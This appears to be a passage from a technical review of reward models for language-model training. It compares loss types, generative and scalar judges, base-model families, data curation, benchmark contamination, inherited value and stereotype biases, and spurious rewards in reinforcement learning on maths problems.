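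However, the data changed along with the subject. People labelled the steps in the maths training set, while a Llama model labelled those for MMLU-Pro. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels, the scalar process model got much worse. The generative process model also had less training data than the outcome model. The team kept only critiques whose verdicts matched the labels, and matching every step is harder than matching one final verdict. This left 94,000 critiques for the process model and 172,000 for the outcome model, and removed many of the long solutions. Process models might therefore do better outside maths if they had reliable labels for each step.

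The generative outcome model's success is the best evidence here for written reasoning, because it holds on three bases from two families. However, the generative models learned from critiques by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model larger than any of these bases, while the scalar models received only labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from QwQ's knowledge. *RRC* has the same problem, except that its extra text came from people.

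### What the reasoning costs

Written reasoning also takes far more compute, which accuracy tables rarely show.

| Source | Scalar model | Generative model that reasons |
|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | equivalent of one generated token | hundreds of tokens |
| *RLBFF*, time per task | under 0.1 seconds | over 10 seconds |
| *RLBFF*, training on eight-GPU machines | 24 hours | 512 hours |
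| Lee and colleagues, time per solution | 0.0005 seconds | 0.057 seconds for outcomes, 0.031 for steps |
| *RRC*, full policy training with 8B reward models | 8.2 hours | 10.5 to 15.2 hours |

The scalar figures for *RLBFF* come from its yes/no model. In Lee and colleagues' timings, the generative models wrote ten critiques per solution and averaged the verdicts. A scalar outcome model could score about 114 solutions in the time the generative outcome model took to score one. The difference matters less in policy training, where writing the responses and updating the policy also take time.

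*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) presents it as an advantage that a generative judge can use more compute on request by reasoning for longer, while a scalar model can't. A single scalar model can't, but a developer with the same compute could use a larger one or give it more responses to choose from. A fair test of written reasoning would compare it with those options. Judges that answer with a single label come closest to using the same compute as scalar models, and on Llama bases they beat scalar models in one study and did worse in another.

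### Verdicts on the claims

| Claim | Matched evidence | Families tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression beats Bradley–Terry | 93.0 against 92.7 in *HelpSteer2-Preference* when both use the strength of preferences | Llama 3.1 | Effectively a tie on a strong base; regression may be safer with a small base and little data |
| Yes/no training on principles beats Bradley–Terry | Leads of 1.1 to 7.4 points in *RLBFF* | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Holds on Llama, though some of the gain comes from hints at test time |
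| Generative models gain more from size | Gains of 1.2 and 1.3 points from 3B to 8B in *GRAM* | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Unsupported; the original comparison mixes output form with family |
| Generative models do better on unfamiliar data | Six points better in *GRAM*, 1.5 points worse in *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Depends on the base or the data |
| Generative models give better rewards for training | Average gains of 1.0 and 0.0 points in *RRC* with probabilities as rewards | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Little gain; counting wins helps, but remains untested with scalar models |
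| Reasoning before the verdict helps | Better on fixed tests, worse for training in seven of eight settings by Raychev and colleagues | Qwen 3 | Helps accuracy when trained by reinforcement learning; the effect on policies is uncertain |
| Written critiques pick correct answers better than plain scores | Best of four designs on three bases in tests by Lee and colleagues | R1-distilled Qwen and Llama, Qwen 3 | Holds for outcome models, at about 100 times the compute and with help from a larger model |
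| Process scoring beats outcome scoring | Better for scalar models in maths, no better across 14 subjects, in the same tests | R1-distilled Qwen and Llama, Qwen 3 | Holds for scalar models in maths with human step labels |

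## Do size and data curation explain the best scores?

Skywork-Reward-V2, the top scalar model on RewardBench 2, uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the loss does not explain its lead. Liu and colleagues credit their 26 million curated preference pairs. Many other developers rely on larger base models. The Skywork team trained several sizes of Llama and Qwen on the same pairs, which makes the effects of data curation and model size easier to test.

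### The same pairs on seven base models

The final training runs all used the same loss, learning rate and batch size.

| Base model | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 85.8 |

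The 78.4 comes from Malik and colleagues; Liu and colleagues report 78.2 for the same model.

In straight-line fits of RewardBench 2 score against the logarithm of model size, each doubling of size adds 4.7 points for Qwen 3 and 6.6 for Llama. A single line through all seven models gives 5.5 points per doubling and accounts for 95% of the variation. But at 8 billion parameters it predicts 81.3 for both families, while one scores about three points higher and the other about three points lower. That 5.7-point gap is slightly more than the line's gain from doubling the size. The slopes also can't continue for long, since the Llama line passes the maximum score of 100 at about 43 billion parameters.

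Most of the difference between the families comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which lies five points above the Qwen line. The two smaller Llama models lie within 2.5 points of it. On the average of seven benchmarks, Llama 3.2 3B is slightly behind Qwen3 4B, but Llama 3.1 8B is 6.5 points ahead of Qwen3 8B. More than a third of Llama's gain on RewardBench 2 from 3 to 8 billion parameters comes from precise instruction following, where its score rises from 45.6 to 66.2 and no other base in the table scores above 50.

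Llama 3.1 8B belongs to a different release from the two smaller models, and that alone may explain its scores. Or the data may suit this base. Liu and colleagues used earlier reward models to decide which pairs to keep, but they don't name those models' base. If it was Llama 3.1 8B, the selection may have favoured pairs that this base learns from easily.

They also trained five more base models on the curated pairs. Gemma 2 gains 11.5 points on RewardBench 2 between its 2B and 9B versions (66.6 to 78.1), but Gemma 3 gains only 1.2 between 1B and 4B (69.8 to 71.0). With the same data, a doubling in size therefore adds from about half a point to more than six points. The Gemma 3 comparison may also mix post-training stages, because only the 1B model's listed name marks it as a chat version. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of these Gemma models, scores higher than Qwen 2.5 7B (67.2).

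### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

Malik and colleagues trained larger models on some of the data mixes in their grid:

| Base model | Preference data | 8B | 70B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu pairs | 63.5 | 66.2 | 2.7 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Tulu and Skywork pairs | 68.2 | 72.2 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu and Skywork pairs | 72.8 | 76.1 | 3.3 |

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters is a little over three doublings, so each doubling adds about one point. This is probably an underestimate, because the team tuned the 8B models much more thoroughly and ran only selected settings at 70B. Still, a developer who extrapolated from Skywork's small models would expect a much larger gain.

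The average also hides losses in some categories. On the combined mix, both 70B models score higher than the smaller models on factuality, maths and ties, but lower on precise instruction following, safety and focus. Focus drops by 11.1 points for Tulu and 4.2 for Llama. A larger base therefore helps most when the reward model has to know or work out the answer.

### Up to 72 billion parameters in one family

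Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, cover a similar range within Qwen 2.5, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as labels. Their measure was the Bradley–Terry loss on twelve test sets, and the effect of size depended on the kind of test:

- On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell at every size as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage.
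- On questions with a known right answer, larger models improved on more of the tests, and smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- On tests of subjective preference, neither more data nor a larger base brought a clear improvement.

Wang and colleagues suggest that style explains the last result. With more training, their models gave less weight to length and rich formatting, which some of the human and AI judges behind those tests favor.

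The choice of measure could also matter. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, always with a gap of 1 between the two scores. Its average loss is 0.61. If the gap grows to 3 and the ranking stays the same, the loss rises to 0.95, because a wrong ranking adds more to the loss when the gap is larger. A larger model could therefore rank more pairs correctly without lowering its loss. Skywork's models do improve with size on a test of human votes, from 65.3% to 70.6% on Qwen 3 and from 66.6% to 77.3% on Llama, but their training data are different too.

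Every WorldPM model is a Qwen 2.5 model, so base model family can't confound these trends, but Llama or Gemma models may not follow them. The team also used the same learning rate and batch size for every model size, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

The source of the data can matter a lot even when the base model is fixed. In a side experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 84.4 on the first RewardBench after training on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, 77.0 with the same number from Reddit and 69.0 with the same number from Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's maths board alone gave 83.3, so preference data can work well for general use without covering general topics.

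### What curation adds

Skywork's pipeline starts from about 40 million public pairs. In the first stage, people check a small part of the pool, and language models label similar pairs, using the checked ones as examples. Over eight rounds, the team trains a reward model on the labelled pairs, finds the ones it gets wrong, and collects more like them. The second stage has no human labelling and keeps a pair if its label agrees with a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs, and also with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

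Liu and colleagues tested many parts of this process. The scores below are averages over several benchmarks.

| What they compared | Result | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds of uncurated data | 70.0 to 72.2 | not named |
| Eight rounds of filtered data | 71.0 to 79.0 | not named |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels flipped | 73.0 to 83.0 | not named |
| Filtering without human guidance | 71.0 to 74.2 | not named |
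| One round of curation by language models alone | gain of 0.1 | not named |
| One round of human curation | gain of 2.3 | not named |
| Human labels without aids, and with search and AI tools | gains of 0.4 and 3.2 | not named |
| 39 public data sets, one reward model for each | best 69.4; all combined 68.9 | not named |
| Training on 1.8% of a 16-million-pair version | beats the best earlier open 70B model | Llama 3.1 8B |

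The eight-round comparisons are strong evidence that curation helped on whichever base the team used. Adding unfiltered pairs did almost nothing, while human guidance added about five points with filtering alone and more than eight with flipped labels. The 0.4 gain from unaided human labels is too small to interpret because the three subsets in that comparison already differed by up to 0.6.

It is harder to tell how much of the benefit would carry over to another base. The team trained Gemma and Qwen 2.5 on the final data but not on the uncurated data. The ranking of public data sets has a similar weakness. The best nine are within 0.9 points of each other on average, but changing the base in Malik and colleagues' grid moved the Tulu pairs' RewardBench 2 score by more than seven points.

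The closest comparison on a known base is between Skywork's two generations. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 73.1 on RewardBench 2 when trained on the original 80,000 pairs and 84.1 when trained on the 26 million. The developer, base and loss are the same, so most of the 11 points probably come from the data, though the learning rate, batch size and number of passes also changed. The gains on the five benchmarks outside the RewardBench series are larger, between 15 and 23 points.

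For the first generation, *Skywork-Reward* includes a small crossed design, with three data sets on two chat models. These are scores on the first RewardBench:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier public mix of 700,000 pairs | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Skywork's chosen sources, 378,000 pairs | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Skywork's selection of about 80,000 pairs | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Going from the first row to the last adds 5.6 points on Llama and 5.7 on Gemma, so here the benefit of the data barely depends on the base. Most of that benefit comes from choosing better sources. Cutting the data from 378,000 pairs to 80,000 adds only 0.7 points on Llama and 1.2 on Gemma, although training then takes much less compute.

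A very different data method also seems to work across families. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* describes preference training on the beginnings and endings of web documents, with no human labels. Training on 11 million tokens of mostly mathematical text raised scores on both RewardBench versions for base models of several families and sizes.

### A 27B Gemma against an 8B Llama

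Neither size nor family seems to determine which of the two original Skywork models scores higher. On RewardBench 2, the Gemma model leads the Llama model by 75.8 to 73.1. But Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a 2024 benchmark paper by Frick and colleagues, reports about 0.55 for Gemma and 0.64 for Llama on one measure of correctness.

Different training data can't explain the reversal. Skywork trained both original models on the same pairs, and later retrained both on a cleaned version, called v0.2, with about 5,000 fewer. Liu and colleagues scored all four models on seven benchmarks, including the two parts of PPE. The figures below are Gemma's lead over Llama in points:

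| Benchmark | Original models | Cleaned models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | +2.7 | +3.5 |
| PPE, human votes | −1.8 | +1.4 |
| PPE, correctness | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| RMB, helpfulness and harmlessness | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| RM-Bench | −3.3 | +2.9 |
| JudgeBench | +3.2 | +3.6 |

The nine-point gap in correctness almost disappears with the original models, where Gemma scores 60.1 and Llama 60.3. Choosing the wrong version therefore could not have produced the gap.

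Faulty inference code might explain the difference between the two sets of results. Gemma 2 limits the size of its attention values, for example, and some fast software skips that step, which can degrade the output. If that happened in 2024, a correct rerun should raise Gemma's score and leave Llama's unchanged. In the later results, Gemma's score is about five points higher, but Llama's is about four points lower, which a bug specific to Gemma can't explain. PPE has several measures of correctness, so the two sets of scores may not be based on the same one. To check, someone would have to run both models through both programs and compare the scores item by item.

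The later results may contain errors. Llama's RM-Bench score falls from 71.8 to 64.7 after cleaning, a large drop for the removal of 5,000 pairs. Every other model in Liu and colleagues' breakdown scores higher on that benchmark's easy items than on its normal ones, but the cleaned Llama model scores 70.5 on easy items and 74.2 on normal ones. A scoring fault seems at least as likely an explanation as the change in data. Dorka's model, which starts from the cleaned Gemma model, also falls from 61.9 to 54.8 on PPE correctness while gaining on RewardBench 2.

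So the reversal is weak evidence that Llama judges correctness better than Gemma. The more reliable finding is that having more than three times as many parameters gave an average lead of only 0.3 points for the original models and 2.1 for the cleaned ones.

### When overlap looks like quality

A data set can also raise a benchmark score because it contains prompts from the test. The reward model learns what a good answer to those questions looks like, without becoming a better judge of new ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of unfamiliar items right and 98% of familiar ones. If 23% of the test is familiar, its score rises by 1.8 points, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of better curation.

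That 23% is close to the real overlap. The RewardBench team told Skywork about the problem, and a check found that 673 of the benchmark's prompts shared a run of more than seven words with the original 80,000 pairs. The older 700,000-pair mix matched more of the benchmark's prompts, 800, but Skywork's selection raised the share of training prompts that matched the benchmark from 2.2% in the larger mix to about 6.6%.

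Most of the matches came from questions that Llama 3.1 405B generated through Magpie, a technique that gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue with a plausible question. RewardBench's developers suspect that the Llama model was trained on the test prompts. If so, other Llama models may have been too, and reward models built on them could score higher even if their preference data contained no test prompts. That contamination would then look like an advantage of the base model family.

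In this case, however, the models retrained on cleaned data gained 0.6 points on Llama and 0.5 on Gemma on the first RewardBench. On RewardBench 2, which has new prompts, they lost 1.3 and 0.5. Inflation from overlap should have produced the opposite pattern, though all four changes are small enough to be noise. The team also used a validation set to decide when to stop the new runs, so the data were not the only change.

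A training set can suit a test without sharing any prompts with it. FsfairX, a Llama 3 reward model trained on the 700,000-pair mix, scores 7.8 points below Skywork's original Llama 3.1 8B model on RewardBench and 10.2 points below it on RewardBench 2, but the two are level on average across the other five benchmarks. Skywork's sources include pairs whose rejected answers look good but contain deliberate errors, and both RewardBench versions test for similar flaws. Likewise, among the 39 public data sets, a set of 100,000 votes from the Chatbot Arena website gave the best result on PPE's human votes, which come from the same site. But its average across all seven benchmarks was almost eight points below the best.

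Liu and colleagues removed any of the 26 million pairs that shared thirteen words in a row with a test prompt. This filter can't catch prompts shorter than thirteen words, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". A later check, which also covered the responses, looked for shared runs as short as five words and found no real overlap. Overlap would also be a poor explanation for Llama's lead over Qwen at 8 billion parameters, since both trained on the same pairs.

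Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new RewardBench agree less closely for outside models than for their own. They see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the old test. They give no overall figures, but published scores allow a rough check:

| Reward models | Number | Correlation between old and new RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues' PPO set | 17 | 0.97 |
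| The same, without flipped labels | 14 | 0.90 |
| Outside scalar models scored by Liu and colleagues | 24 | 0.87 |
| The same, without InternLM2 | 21 | 0.93 |

Part of the difference comes from the three deliberately bad models, whose very low scores on both tests strengthen the correlation. Much of the rest comes from the three InternLM2 reward models, which score 10 to 15 points lower on the new test than a line through the other 21 results would predict. They share a developer, a base model family and 2.4 million private preference pairs, any of which could be the cause. This correlation is poor evidence that developers tuned their models to the old benchmark, though some may well have.

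## What besides accuracy does a reward model take from its base?

Changing the base model can shift a reward model's accuracy by several points. Many prompts have no single right response, and for these the base may also influence which of several good answers scores highest. A policy trained on those scores would drift towards the favoured answers even if the reward model's accuracy stayed the same.

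### Every token as an answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called exhaustive token search to expose such preferences. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2. Sorting the tokens by score gives a complete ranking, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thought of trying.

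Two of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues studied, both from the GRM series, have the same developer and preference data but different bases. The one built on Gemma 2 2B scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Llama 3.2 3B scored "freedom" highest, though "LOVE" came fourth on the Llama model's list, only 0.11 points behind. The bottom of the rankings differed more. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to words for some minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that this comes from the preference data, since such words often appear in rejected responses.

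The follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, reports that sharing a base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly the ten models ranked tokens, across all 45 possible pairs. But when the original study put base, developer, size and closeness in RewardBench rank into one regression, closeness in rank accounted for almost all of the explanatory power, and the base's contribution was no longer significant at the 5% level.

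The 27% is probably too high an estimate of the base's effect. Three of the four Gemma models are Skywork's or started from Skywork's weights, so pairs that share a base often share data too. The adjusted estimate is probably too low, because a reward model's benchmark rank depends partly on its base.

### Agency and communion

For the follow-up, the team used word lists from psychology. One of them, the Big Two dictionary, covers two broad kinds of value. Agency is about achieving one's own goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion is about relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The team expanded the dictionary's word stems by hand into 963 words and used only the nouns for the main comparison.

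They also replaced the single question with 54 versions. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, and the wording varied slightly, for example with "of all time" in place of "ever". They took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words for each of ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3.x.

When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher, with differences of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a random value from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families' rankings overlap a great deal. The Llama models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3,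 compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma models.

The order reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. This makes the result much more convincing, because a reward model that gave certain words high scores whatever the question would favour them both times. Christian and colleagues had already found a bias of that kind in many of the ten models, where common words scored higher than rare ones even after adjusting for how positive or negative the words were.

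A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, gave weaker results. The Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher as the best thing, while the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction under both questions, so they could come from the words themselves and be weak evidence about values.

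### Was the difference there before reward training?

Comparing ten public reward models trained on different data can't show where a preference came from. The team therefore turned to the underlying language models and measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each of 82 nouns as an answer. The same pattern appeared in both the chat and raw pretrained versions, including the reversal when the models were asked for the worst thing. For these two models, the difference goes back to pretraining.

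They also treated the gap between two language models as a reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known best solution,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives the reward that would turn one model into the other. Apart from a constant for each prompt, it is β times the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Very rare tokens cause trouble here. If one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other 10⁻⁶, the logarithm of the ratio is 13.8, although neither model would ever write it. The team's remedy was to weight the difference by the average probability:

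score = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

The rare token now scores about 0.000007. A word that falls from 60% in the first model to 20% in the second scores −0.44. To test the measure, the team trained a Gemma model to answer with ten words about authority, and those words received the ten highest scores.

In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 chat model with a Llama 3.x one, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap tended to grow with model size, which could happen even if larger models don't have stronger values. A larger Gemma model may just give "Love" a higher probability, leaving almost none for "Freedom", and the logarithm turns that tiny probability into a large score.

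### The same training on two bases

The team then trained its own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Everything else was the same: the Bradley–Terry loss, the learning rate, the batch size and two passes over the data. The team trained one pair on Skywork's cleaned set of about 77,000 preferences, and the others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preferences from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

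In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models in agency and communion was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining. More preference data narrowed the gap, whichever collection it came from, and roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to remove most of it.

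| Bases compared | Preference pairs | Loss | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Bradley–Terry | still open, smaller with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Bradley–Terry | mostly gone |
| Llama and Gemma (the public GRM models) | 632,000, then Skywork's set | Bradley–Terry with a regulariser | wide |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and either of the others | up to 106,000 | Bradley–Terry | still open |

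The GRM models were trained on about six times as much data as the team's largest run, so their wide gap needs another explanation. Their developers kept the base model's original output layer and added a regulariser, a loss term that preserves the network's ability to write text. The team thinks this may also preserve the base's preferences. If so, the regulariser involves a trade-off, because a similar text-prediction loss made a Llama 8B reward model more accurate on unfamiliar data in the GRAM experiments. Nobody has trained a pair of models on the same 632,000 preferences without the regulariser as a control.

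The Qwen results are the hardest to explain as only a bias left over from pretraining, which should be largest at the start and then fade. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma, and their distance from the others didn't shrink during the Skywork run; if anything, it grew. The base may also affect what a reward model learns from the preference data, though a single run is weak evidence for that.

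Other parts of the set-up also limit these results. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it may preserve more of the base than full training does. They trained each combination of base and data only once, so the size of the random variation is unknown. Their models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, while the ten public ones have up to 27 billion. All 54 prompts are variations on two questions with one-word answers. Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring longer responses and saw similar patterns, but they didn't test ordinary paragraphs of advice, where such a preference would matter more.

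The team didn't train any policies either. In theory, even small preferences in the reward model could affect a policy trained on it. With β at 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, the formula for the optimal policy implies that a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by e², or about seven. Real training stops well short of that optimum. But if the policy and the reward model share a base, the policy already tends to favor the same answers before training starts.

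RewardBench 2's ties domain penalises a reward model for spreading its scores widely among equally good answers, but it doesn't record which of those answers the model favours. A Llama and a Gemma reward model could therefore get the same ties score despite having opposite preferences.

### A preference for the base model's own text

Language models used as judges tend to favour their own text. Malik and colleagues checked whether reward models favour text from the model they were built on. They had reward models built on Tulu, Llama Instruct and Qwen rank eight language models' responses to each of 977 prompts.

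Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's responses higher than other reward models ranked the same responses, and the same pattern held for Llama and Tulu. Malik and colleagues describe the effect as slight but statistically significant. The comparison has to be between reward models ranking the same text because the responses differed in quality, so a high rank for Qwen's text could reflect its quality.

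Training data could have produced this result, since the Tulu preference pairs include responses that Tulu wrote. When the reward models were separated by data source, training on the Tulu pairs did increase the preference for Tulu's text, but the base still had an effect within each source.

Reward models built on Tulu and Llama Instruct each favour text from their own base model. The two base models have the same pretrained ancestor, so this preference must come from post-training, unlike the difference in agency and communion, which was already present in the pretrained models. The preference may have little to do with recognising an author, because a base model's post-training shapes both how it writes and what its reward model treats as a good answer, so the two would match.

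The effect matters most when a reward model compares text from several sources, for instance to filter training data or score a benchmark. A benchmark whose correct responses all came from Llama would give Llama-based reward models an undeserved lead. RewardBench 2 draws on 20 models to limit this. In its precise instruction following section, the four responses to a prompt also come from the same model, so a preference for one model's text can't affect the choice. Such a preference probably doesn't explain the lineage effect in PPO either, because a bonus that all of the policy's responses receive doesn't change which of them PPO reinforces.

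### Stereotypes and benchmark rank

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, examined whether more accurate reward models are also less prejudiced. They tested 27 models, 24 of which had scores on the first RewardBench. Eleven of those 24 are chat models rather than dedicated reward models. They were trained mostly with DPO, and their probabilities can serve as an implicit reward.

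The stereotype test used StereoSet, in which each item has a short context and three possible next sentences: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is irrelevant. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", for example, the three are "He came here illegally", "He is a legal citizen" and "The knee was bruised". The main test compares the first two. Higher-ranked models more often preferred the sentence that goes against the stereotype for race and religion, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.42, but for gender the correlation was weakly negative. Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferred the gender stereotype, and none preferred its opposite.

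Ghazaryan and Dönmez then subtracted each base family's average from its members' scores. Within families, the correlations were −0.06 for race and −0.01 for religion. Some families do better on both the benchmark and StereoSet, but higher-ranked models within a family did not do visibly better on StereoSet.

Including the chat models may obscure a benefit within families, because they differ from the reward models in more than family. In a new calculation from the published scores of only the 13 dedicated reward models, with the three oldest grouped as Llama 2, adjusting for family lowers the correlation from 0.65 to 0.18 for race and from 0.74 to 0.38 for religion. Family still accounts for much of the relationship. But so few of these models share a family that the 95% intervals are wide, from about −0.6 to 0.8 for race and −0.4 to 0.9 for religion, so a real benefit within families remains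 possible.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that base family is a better predictor of stereotype avoidance than benchmark rank, but that doesn't make the base the cause. The percentages below, converted from their log-odds, show how often a reward model preferred the sentence that goes against the stereotype.

| Reward model | Base | RewardBench | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM | Llama 3.1 70B | 95.0 | 56% | 56% |
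| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Gemma 2 27B | 94.0 | 60% | 62% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8 | 57% | 60% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | InternLM2 20B | 90.6 | 69% | 70% |
| ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B | 90.5 | 54% | 54% |
| OffsetBias | Llama 3 8B | 89.7 | 70% | 73% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 67% | 67% |

The two Skywork models share their preference data but have different bases, and they differ by only two or three points, well within the sampling error. ArmoRM and OffsetBias both have Llama 3 8B bases but differ by 16 and 19 points. OffsetBias's training data was designed to remove biases. The two InternLM2 models score alike, but they share a developer and preference data as well as a family. In this table at least, the preference data may explain similarities attributed to the base family. The three Skywork V2 models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) allow a closer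 comparison because they share a training pipeline but have different bases (Llama 8B, Qwen 8B and Qwen 0.6B).

A high percentage isn't always a good sign. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also paired the stereotypical sentence with the irrelevant one, and OffsetBias preferred the irrelevant sentence 69% of the time, so it may be avoiding stereotypes partly by ignoring the context. The results also depend on the prompt's wording. Adding an instruction to continue the text lowered InternLM2-7B's preference for sentences that go against stereotypes from 59% of all pairs to 45%.

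### Did OffsetBias fix length bias?

OffsetBias also appears in an earlier study of length bias, the tendency of reward models to give longer responses higher scores. The Korean company NCSOFT developed it to correct this and other biases in FsfairX. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses doesn't isolate length bias, because the long responses may also be more complete or better written.

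Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, tried to isolate the effect of one attribute by having GPT-4o rewrite each response to change only that attribute. GPT-4o also makes other changes, such as fixing typos, so they had it rewrite the new version back again and compared the two rewrites. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant raised the score to −5.6, as if the vowel had lowered it by two points. Rewriting it back to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6, which showed that the increase came from fixing the typos and that the vowel had made no difference.

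OffsetBias had much less length bias than FsfairX in the simple comparison. The improvement was smaller in the comparison of rewrites, mainly because the simple comparison had overestimated FsfairX's length bias. OffsetBias may also have started to penalise complexity. The confounding in this case comes from the test responses, not from the base model family. Both models have a Llama 3 base, and sharing it did not prevent the confounding.

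Reber and colleagues' method assumes that GPT-4o's unwanted changes are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, because making a response longer usually adds content and making it shorter removes some. Their estimate of the effect of length may therefore still include some of the value of the extra content.

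## Do findings about reward signals carry over to another family of trained models?

The policy has a base model too, and a reward that improves one policy may not improve another. The clearest evidence comes from maths training that uses no reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the policy's final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The same program can score any policy, so researchers can keep the reward fixed and change only the policy's family.

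### Coin tosses as a reward

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in maths, with five different rewards, keeping everything else the same, including the training algorithm, GRPO. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems, before this training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the right answer | 29.1 |
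| Majority vote | the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | the untrained model's most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models also improved clearly with the other four rewards, including the one given for incorrect answers. But Ai2's OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained from the informative rewards. The meaningless rewards left most models outside the Qwen family unchanged or worse.

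### What a study on Qwen alone would find

Suppose a team tests a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gains 20 points. That gain would not show that the reward works, because training with random rewards gains slightly more. A fairer baseline is the same model trained with random rewards. Against that baseline, rewarding correct answers adds 7.7 points, and rewarding the presence of a boxed answer loses 7.6. Both figures are rough because results vary a lot between random-reward runs.

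Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods. One rewards agreement with the policy's own majority answer on the test questions, and the other trains on a single solved example. Both matched correct rewards on Qwen models but often gave no gain on other families. In the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, the team recommends testing on several families and including meaningless rewards as a control.

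The starting score is another weakness. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH-500 without any training. If that means percentage points, the gain is nearly as large as the one from the coin tosses. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which shows the model a few solved examples and requires no training.

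### Clipping and existing habits

GRPO has the policy write a group of responses to each problem, then gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

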